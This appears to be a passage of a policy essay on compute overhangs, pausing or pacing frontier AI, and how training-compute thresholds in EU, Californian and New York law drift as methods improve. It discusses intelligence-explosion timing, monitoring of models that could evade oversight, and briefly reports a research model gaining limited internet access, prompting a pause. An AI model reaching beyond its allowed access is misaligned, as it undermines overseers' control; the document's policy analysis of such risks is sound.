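How a ban would affect chip orders depends partly on how developers use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a developer that uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. If a ban freed all of that 64% for serving customers, the developer could serve more than four times as many without buying more chips. It might stop ordering chips for a year or more, depending on how fast demand grew.

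### A two-year pause in numbers

A simple model shows how much depends on these purchases. In it, effective compute is a developer's computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion, has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. Newer chips also do more calculation per dollar, so we assume that capacity grows threefold a year. We assume that methods also become three times as efficient each year, slightly below the 3.5-fold estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Without a pause, effective compute then grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold in two years.

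During a two-year pause, let capacity grow by a factor h each year and the efficiency of methods by a factor m. When training resumes, the jump in years of normal progress is

jump = 2 × ln(h × m) / ln 9

Two years minus the jump is how far developers are still behind the path without a pause. In the table, "purchases fall" means capacity grows only 20% a year.

| During the pause | Effective compute at the end (start = 1) | Jump, in months of normal progress | Compared with no pause |
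|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow as before, method research continues | 81 | 24 | Level |
| Chips grow as before, method research at half speed | 27 | 18 | 6 months behind |
| Chips grow as before, method research stops | 9 | 12 | 12 months behind |
| Purchases fall, method research continues | 13 | 14 | 10 months behind |
| Purchases fall, method research stops | 1.4 | 2 | 22 months behind |

The full jump happens only if chips and methods both advance as if there were no pause. Developers then reach the same point on the same date as they would have without a pause, but the public skips every model in between. If chip purchases fall and research on methods stops, the pause delays progress by almost two years and causes hardly any jump.

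The result also depends on how fast methods normally improve. If they improve sixfold a year, a recent central estimate, chips account for less of normal progress. If chip growth continued and method research stopped, the jump would then be about nine months instead of twelve.

In this model, a pause can't put the world ahead of where it would have been without one unless chips or methods grow faster during the pause than they otherwise would have. That could happen if smaller companies caught up with the leaders during the pause and then spent heavily to compete with them. A developer could also put a larger share of its chips into a single training run after the ban. Tripling the share would add six months to any of the jumps, although the developer could have done this without a pause.

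Research on methods would probably slow if a ban stopped large training runs. Researchers need those runs to learn which ideas work at scale. They also increasingly rely on AI models to do part of the research, and a ban would deprive them of better ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models slower compute growth as slowing AI progress as a whole. Still, unused ideas can accumulate for a long time. In 1998, CPLEX's developers had thirty years of unused theory to draw on, and AI developers might have a smaller backlog of the same kind after a ban.

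The jumps in the table are also somewhat too large, because a large training run takes months. Developers who moved straight to 81 times the effective compute would probably run into failures that the intermediate models would have revealed earlier.

### Plan A and its spare compute

The most detailed recent version of the overhang argument is a criticism of a plan to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to halt software progress from about 2030, just before AI research began to accelerate by itself, but they would keep adding compute.

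Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares pausing AI development while compute grows to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the Plan A deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks (365 days divided by 5²). In 2040 it would last about 14 hours. Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators had judged too dangerous to use, and anyone who broke the deal could apply them immediately.

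These times depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), also published by Forethought, suggests that 3.5 times as much compute makes a laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast. By that rule, a hundredfold increase would speed research up only about elevenfold, and the explosion of 2033 would take five weeks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that some steps take a fixed time, such as waiting a week for an experiment's result, and more compute won't shorten them.

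The AI Futures Project knowingly accepts this danger. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, explains that algorithms leak easily to secret projects, whereas inspectors can watch and guard data centres. With plenty of compute, developers can also use safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in words that people can read. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could easily destroy the other's and remove the surplus if the deal failed.

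Forethought doubts that either government would do this. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and it would also have to destroy chip factories to stop the rival from rebuilding. The member of the Plan A team cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. The team member also says that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, partly because of the accumulated chips, but thinks that even a crude slowdown would probably be better than none.

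Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite policy, which would ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. No spare compute would build up, and developers would use better methods as they found them. The main drawback is that making AI more capable by adding compute is probably safer than doing so by changing its software. Secret projects could also steal the new methods. But this policy would be easier to reverse, since governments can allow more construction later, while hardly anyone would agree to scrap finished data centres.

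### Slowing down instead of stopping

By the autumn of 2026 much of the debate was about "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced models without necessarily stopping it. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded a week later with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for American law, beginning with a temporary pause.

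Another option would require developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, with the code and results made public. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. A different option would allow companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Neither rule would limit how many chips a company can buy.

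Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, published a simpler version in November. Companies would record what every chip was doing, and independent auditors would check the totals. Research that makes models more capable could use at most 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

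If a company limits research to a fixed percentage of its compute, the limit becomes looser as the company grows. Cutting research's share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, but if the company's total compute triples every year, 15% of it will equal the original research compute after about 16 months. The rest of the chips will be serving customers, so if the company then abandoned the limit, it could quadruple its research compute almost at once. Because customers would keep paying for new chips throughout, this kind of slowdown is more likely than a full pause to build up hardware.

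The length of the delay depends on how much research slows when it has fewer chips. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, models the growth of software efficiency as research effort divided by a difficulty that rises as software improves. According to the post, a real tenfold cut in compute would probably slow progress more than the model predicts, because the model assumes developers never have to train a new design from scratch.

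Parrack argues that a large reserve of compute makes pacing feasible. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China but is only a few months ahead in research. If it slowed its research and China started to catch up, American companies could use twice as much compute for research as China does and still have most of their compute left. The argument assumes that chip purchases continue and export controls keep working. It also requires American companies to be able to speed up quickly, which is what worries people about an overhang.

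Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says less about hardware in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach safety researchers much, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly objects that a pause doesn't give people the most time with models at the critical levels of ability, and recommends adjustable limits on research compute.

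In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) replied the next day that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligence safe would take many years.

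A single company could also pause and wait to see whether others followed. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which the company moves its researchers to safety work and products, and resumes training if its competitors carry on. This would keep talented people in the company and bring in revenue, both of which Heninger expected a ban to damage. Irving would accept either a halt to large training runs alone or one that also covers small experiments aimed at making models more capable. If such a pause lasted two years and chip growth continued as before, the jump in the table would be up to 24 months with the narrower halt and about 12 with the broader one.

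In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still considers a pause a blunder but expects governments to try pacing soon and wants them to prepare. Leicht thinks companies could easily get around limits on inputs such as compute, and so would add safety tests and a cap on how much progress developers may make in a given time. Of these measures, the cap would deal with an overhang most directly. Even if a company had 81 times its old effective compute, it could use only part of the increase at first. But regulators would need a reliable measure of progress, and they would have to enforce the cap just when companies had the most to gain from breaking it.

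Pacing might also suit the companies financially. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, uses "overhang" in yet another sense, to mean the gap between what models can do and the products that companies have built with them. Slower progress would give the companies time to close this gap. Thompson also expects AI agents, which use many tokens, to need all the compute now under construction. If so, chip purchases might stay high during a slowdown, and the rows of the table with the larger jumps would be more realistic.

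OpenAI has tried two short pauses. On August 18, 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. We can learn little about an overhang from either pause. In the model above, two weeks add about 4% to a developer's computing capacity, and about 9% to its effective compute if method research continues. Nobody could detect a jump that small in the next model's abilities. Companies also order chips and plan data centres many months ahead, so we can't learn from a two-week pause whether a longer one would make them buy less.

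## What do the cases mean for rules triggered by training compute?

OpenAI imposed both of those pauses on itself. The laws on advanced AI models mostly take effect when a model's training passes a threshold set in FLOP. As methods improve, developers need fewer FLOP to build a model of a given ability, so the kind of model legislators meant to cover can drop below a fixed threshold within a few years.

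### The thresholds in force

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds. The higher one, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the law itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, a model trained with more compute than that counts as having "high impact capabilities" and therefore as a systemic risk, unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. A model above it that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer has lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

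Neither figure is absolute. A developer can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member governments can block the change. Under the law, one reason to change the figure is algorithmic improvement.

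California's threshold is ten times higher. *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each such model before or at release. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A California Assembly analysis defines these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the legislature can change the figures. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definitions, but the final law has the Department of Technology review them every year and make recommendations. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

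New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it uses the same two figures as California's law. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models (the most advanced ones), according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

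| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Documentation, copyright policy | The Commission |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report; above $500 million in revenue, also a safety plan | The state legislature |
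| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California | The state legislature |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology | Reports to the government | The Commerce Department |

### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore riskier, and that compute is easier to work with than any other indicator of risk. It is a single number that a developer can roughly estimate before training starts, from how many chips it plans to use and for how long. Outsiders can in principle check the number against records of the chips.

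Compute also costs money, so universities and small companies stay below a high threshold. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that reaching the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

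Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk and say regulators shouldn't rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a developer needs.

In the same year Sara Hooker, who had written about the hardware lottery, argued that the link between compute and risk is too loose, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023. Smaller models released a year later, including the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, easily beat it on standard tests. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the small Llama about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. Any threshold between those two figures would have covered Falcon but not the stronger Llama.

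The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. The harder question is how often to update a threshold and whether to raise or lower it.

### How fast does a fixed threshold drift?

Suppose a certain ability takes C₀ FLOP of training today, and better methods cut the requirement g-fold every year. After t years,

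compute needed = C₀ / gᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train just reaches the Californian threshold. If g is 6, a recent central estimate for language models, training a model of the same ability two years later takes 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold as well. After four years it takes less than 10²³ FLOP, so under the Commission's guidelines the model would not normally count even as general-purpose.

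The table repeats the calculation for slower rates from earlier in the history of computing.

| Yearly gain from methods (g) | Where a rate like this occurred | FLOP needed after 2 years | FLOP needed after 4 years | Time until the need falls to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | PC chess programs from 1995 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 13 years |
| 1.7 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 years |
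| 2.8 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 6 | Language models, recent estimate | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² | 15 months |

If methods improved at the rate seen in chess, a legislature could set a compute threshold and leave it unchanged for a decade. At the recent rate for language models, 15 months of progress would cover the whole gap between California's threshold and Europe's. Part of this gain may depend on scale, in which case developers of smaller models would benefit less and the thresholds would become outdated more slowly.

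Whether drift matters depends on what the threshold is for. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a fixed threshold soon fails because the compute needed to reach that ability falls. If lawmakers mainly worry about new abilities that nobody has studied yet, they need to cover the most advanced models of each year. A fixed threshold can do that for as long as developers keep spending more compute on their best models. If the largest training run takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and such runs grow threefold a year, the largest run of 2028 will take 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is far above the Californian threshold, even though a company could by then match the best model of 2026 with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

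Chess suggests that spending on computing may not keep rising. A hypothetical 1997 law covering any chess machine able to examine 100 million positions a second would have applied to Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million. But IBM retired Deep Blue after the match with Kasparov, and later progress came mostly from programs for ordinary computers. On the hardware used for hippke's rating list, Stockfish 8 examines fewer than a million positions a second, yet its rating there is about 450 points above Kasparov's. The best players in the world, and not only cheap imitations of Deep Blue, therefore ended up below the law's threshold.

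### The Claude models below 10²⁶

AI developers have much more reason to keep spending than IBM did after 1997. Even so, data from Anthropic suggests that some leading models are already below California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released during the year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

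SB 53's main duties apply to frontier models, so Anthropic doesn't legally have to publish a report on a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, though it publishes long reports on its major models anyway. The day after Kaplan's post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quoted it as adding that in many cases the models used "considerably less". A colleague of Kaplan's had also confirmed that the figure includes training after pretraining.

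A reply to that post pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶. The same commenter guesses that a typical Opus model of the previous generation uses 450 billion weights for each token and learned from 60 tokens per weight, or 27 trillion in total. That gives

6 × 450 × 10⁹ × 27 × 10¹² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the guess is right, these models used less training compute than California's threshold but seven times Europe's. Fixed thresholds would then still cover the strongest models, but California's would do so only narrowly and would miss models slightly behind them.

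*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the price assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The company could evidently afford much larger runs, but most of its compute goes to experiments, other stages of development and customers. A developer's total compute can therefore grow at a very different rate from the size of its training runs, and the laws' thresholds apply only to the size of training runs.

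Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have usually been too high. This weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that outsiders can check the figure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) relied on outside analysts when it stated that only a few models exceeded California's threshold. A regulator with access to a company's records could check the figure more accurately, but a journalist or a rival evidently can't. The problem is timely because the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists external verifiability among the criteria for the yearly review. Compute still does well on other criteria, including simplicity and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply.

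### Compute spent after pretraining

The result also depends on which calculations count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose pretraining took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 3% below the European threshold if only pretraining counts. Later training that used more than about 3% of the pretraining compute would put it above. The EU AI Act counts later training, and its recital (explanatory note) on this point includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that another model writes for training. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

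It is important to include these stages, because they now produce much of the improvement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's post, gives some examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pretraining, so they predicted text about equally well. On Anthropic's index of abilities they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. (The index scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little.)

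Neither law counts the compute used to run a model, which also affects what the model can do. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits how much compute an AI agent can use in a test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit changes an agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Earlier results, from March 2026, suggested that modest limits make agents look less capable of hacking than they are.

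A million copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each writing 1.1 million tokens a day, would use about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day and pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about three months. But a legislature could hardly count this compute toward a model's total, because it depends on what customers do after release, and nobody would know in advance whether the law applied. It makes more sense for regulators to require tests with generous compute limits.

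### Lowering or indexing the threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep covering models of the same ability at g = 6, California would have to divide its threshold by six every year. After four years the threshold would be 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, and a training run of that size costs about $107,000 at today's chip prices. The law would then apply to university laboratories and very small companies, most of which would be building models with no dangerous abilities.

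Many more models will pass even the present thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. It assumes that training runs will keep growing, so Anthropic's news suggests that the totals may be too high.

A legislature that cares about the newest abilities could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tried a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the record, and found that it would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for regulators to examine properly. But the threshold would rise with the record, so the rule might not cover a model as dangerous as one it covered two years earlier.

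An automatic index would also need a reliable value for g. Ho and colleagues, who produced the sixfold estimate, give a range of 1 to 50. Over two years, an index based on the lowest rate would leave California's threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, while one based on the highest would cut it to 4 × 10²². The rates also differ between fields and change over time. Planning software mostly improved at a fairly steady pace, but in 1998 one version of CPLEX was ten times as fast as the previous one. A similar gain in AI training would equal the difference between the Californian and European thresholds, and it could occur between two yearly reviews.

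For this reason, an official who can act quickly is probably more useful than a formula. The European Commission has that power, but California's Department of Technology can only write to the legislature, which then has to pass a bill.

### Testing the model instead

Another approach is to measure what a model can do. This avoids drift because the result of an ability test doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used. In chess, Elo ratings would have shown that Stockfish on a PC was stronger than Deep Blue, even to someone who knew nothing about the hardware. EU law already allows the European Commission to classify a model based on its capabilities.

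The main difficulty is that a developer can't test a model until it exists, and by then staff may already be using it or someone may have stolen it. Heim and Koessler favour compute partly because regulators can act on it earlier.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed an intermediate approach in which each company would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss accounts for better pretraining methods, because a model that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute still reaches the limit. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But as the three Sonnet models show, it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Companies also calculate loss on different collections of text. According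 to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that if a rule limited only pretraining, developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, which carries safety risks of its own.

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and what share of model development is done by AI. Independent evaluators with access to the company's internal processes would take part.

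A test can also miss an ability that a model already has. A regulator who had cleared GPT-3 because of its poor arithmetic would have been wrong once researchers discovered step-by-step prompting, which needed no further training. Regulators can only guard against this by retesting existing models whenever someone finds a better way to use them. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, but a test result may create more false confidence because it looks like a direct measurement.

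### Rules for companies that spend a lot

Some lawmakers would regulate companies more than individual models. California and New York already consider both compute and revenue. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

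A threshold based on the cost of training a model goes out of date even faster than one based on compute, because chips also get cheaper. If the price of calculation halves every eighteen months and methods improve sixfold a year, the cost of a given ability falls about 9.5-fold a year. Matching a model that costs $100 million today would then cost about $1.1 million in two years. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have raised its cost thresholds with inflation every year, making this problem slightly worse. The bill would also have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, which would have been more useful for keeping up with better methods. In explaining the veto, Newsom objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

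A company's total spending is a steadier measure. Anthropic's grows about fourfold a year whether or not its training runs grow, so a rule covering every model from any company that spends that much would have included the Claude models below 10²⁶. California is moving in this direction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's government recommended setting baseline safety standards for all AI companies, requiring independent testing both during and after training, and giving the state the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

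A bill introduced soon afterwards would apply that cap to compute. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI laboratories can use for self-improvement, and a state office would adjust the limit every quarter. Regulators would need to know how each company uses its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this, along with how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee it.

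In the historical cases, some of the important steps came from companies that spend a lot, and others did not. IBM built Deep Blue, and Google's researchers invented the transformer. But AlexNet ran on about $1,000 worth of gaming cards in a university, a professor and a doctoral student revived Gomory's cuts, and volunteers develop Stockfish, the strongest chess program. A rule based on revenue or total spending would not have covered the last three.

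Even when a language-model method was cheap to develop, getting the most out of it has usually taken a lot of money. The first transformers trained on eight GPUs, and their abilities became remarkable only after companies scaled them up. If new methods keep following this pattern, a rule triggered by training compute will cover most dangerous models when they first appear. It won't cover small groups that reproduce those models two or three years later.

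### Limits on chips and on research

Governments could also regulate the hardware. The 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster of linked computers in one data centre that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, and inspectors can visit it before anyone has trained a model there.

But the speed of a cluster doesn't limit the total compute of a training run, because a developer can run a smaller cluster for longer. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed. At 40% of peak speed, about 32,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If methods improve sixfold a year, training an equally capable model in the same time takes about 900 chips after two years and 25 after four. Running a finished model can take even less hardware. A single gaming card from 2020 has enough memory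 to run a modern model that is much better than GPT-3.

This is why Anthropic's disclosure worried people who favour an international agreement based on counting chips. backslashN notes that Plan A would let developers publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. The commenter who estimated the size of the Opus models was less worried. If Anthropic's Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and this year's methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a secret project would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, which currently means running tens of thousands of chips for three months.

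The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic unless governments stop its development, drew the stricter conclusion that an agreement has to slow g itself. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to inspection. GPT-3's training run would fall in the monitored range, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would be banned.

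The draft would also prohibit research that makes AI training more efficient or otherwise leads towards superintelligence. The formula shows why hardware limits alone would not last. In 90 days, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP. If methods improve sixfold a year, then a little over four years from now the same cluster could produce an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the ban on research kept g close to 1, the limits could last for decades.

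Limits on training compute might themselves slow some of the progress in methods, since much of the past gain in language models seems to have come from improvements that depend on scale. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could not use improvements that help only in larger runs, and would have trouble discovering them.

Much other research, however, needs little hardware. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied would have been possible with eight H100s or a comparable budget, and contestants found Muon on a machine of that size. The draft treaty would allow twice as much hardware without registration. Inspectors can count chips from delivery records and power use, but they would find it much harder to detect a few people trying out ideas on eight of them. The ban would also do little about methods that are already public but not properly tested, as Gomory's cuts were for thirty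 years.
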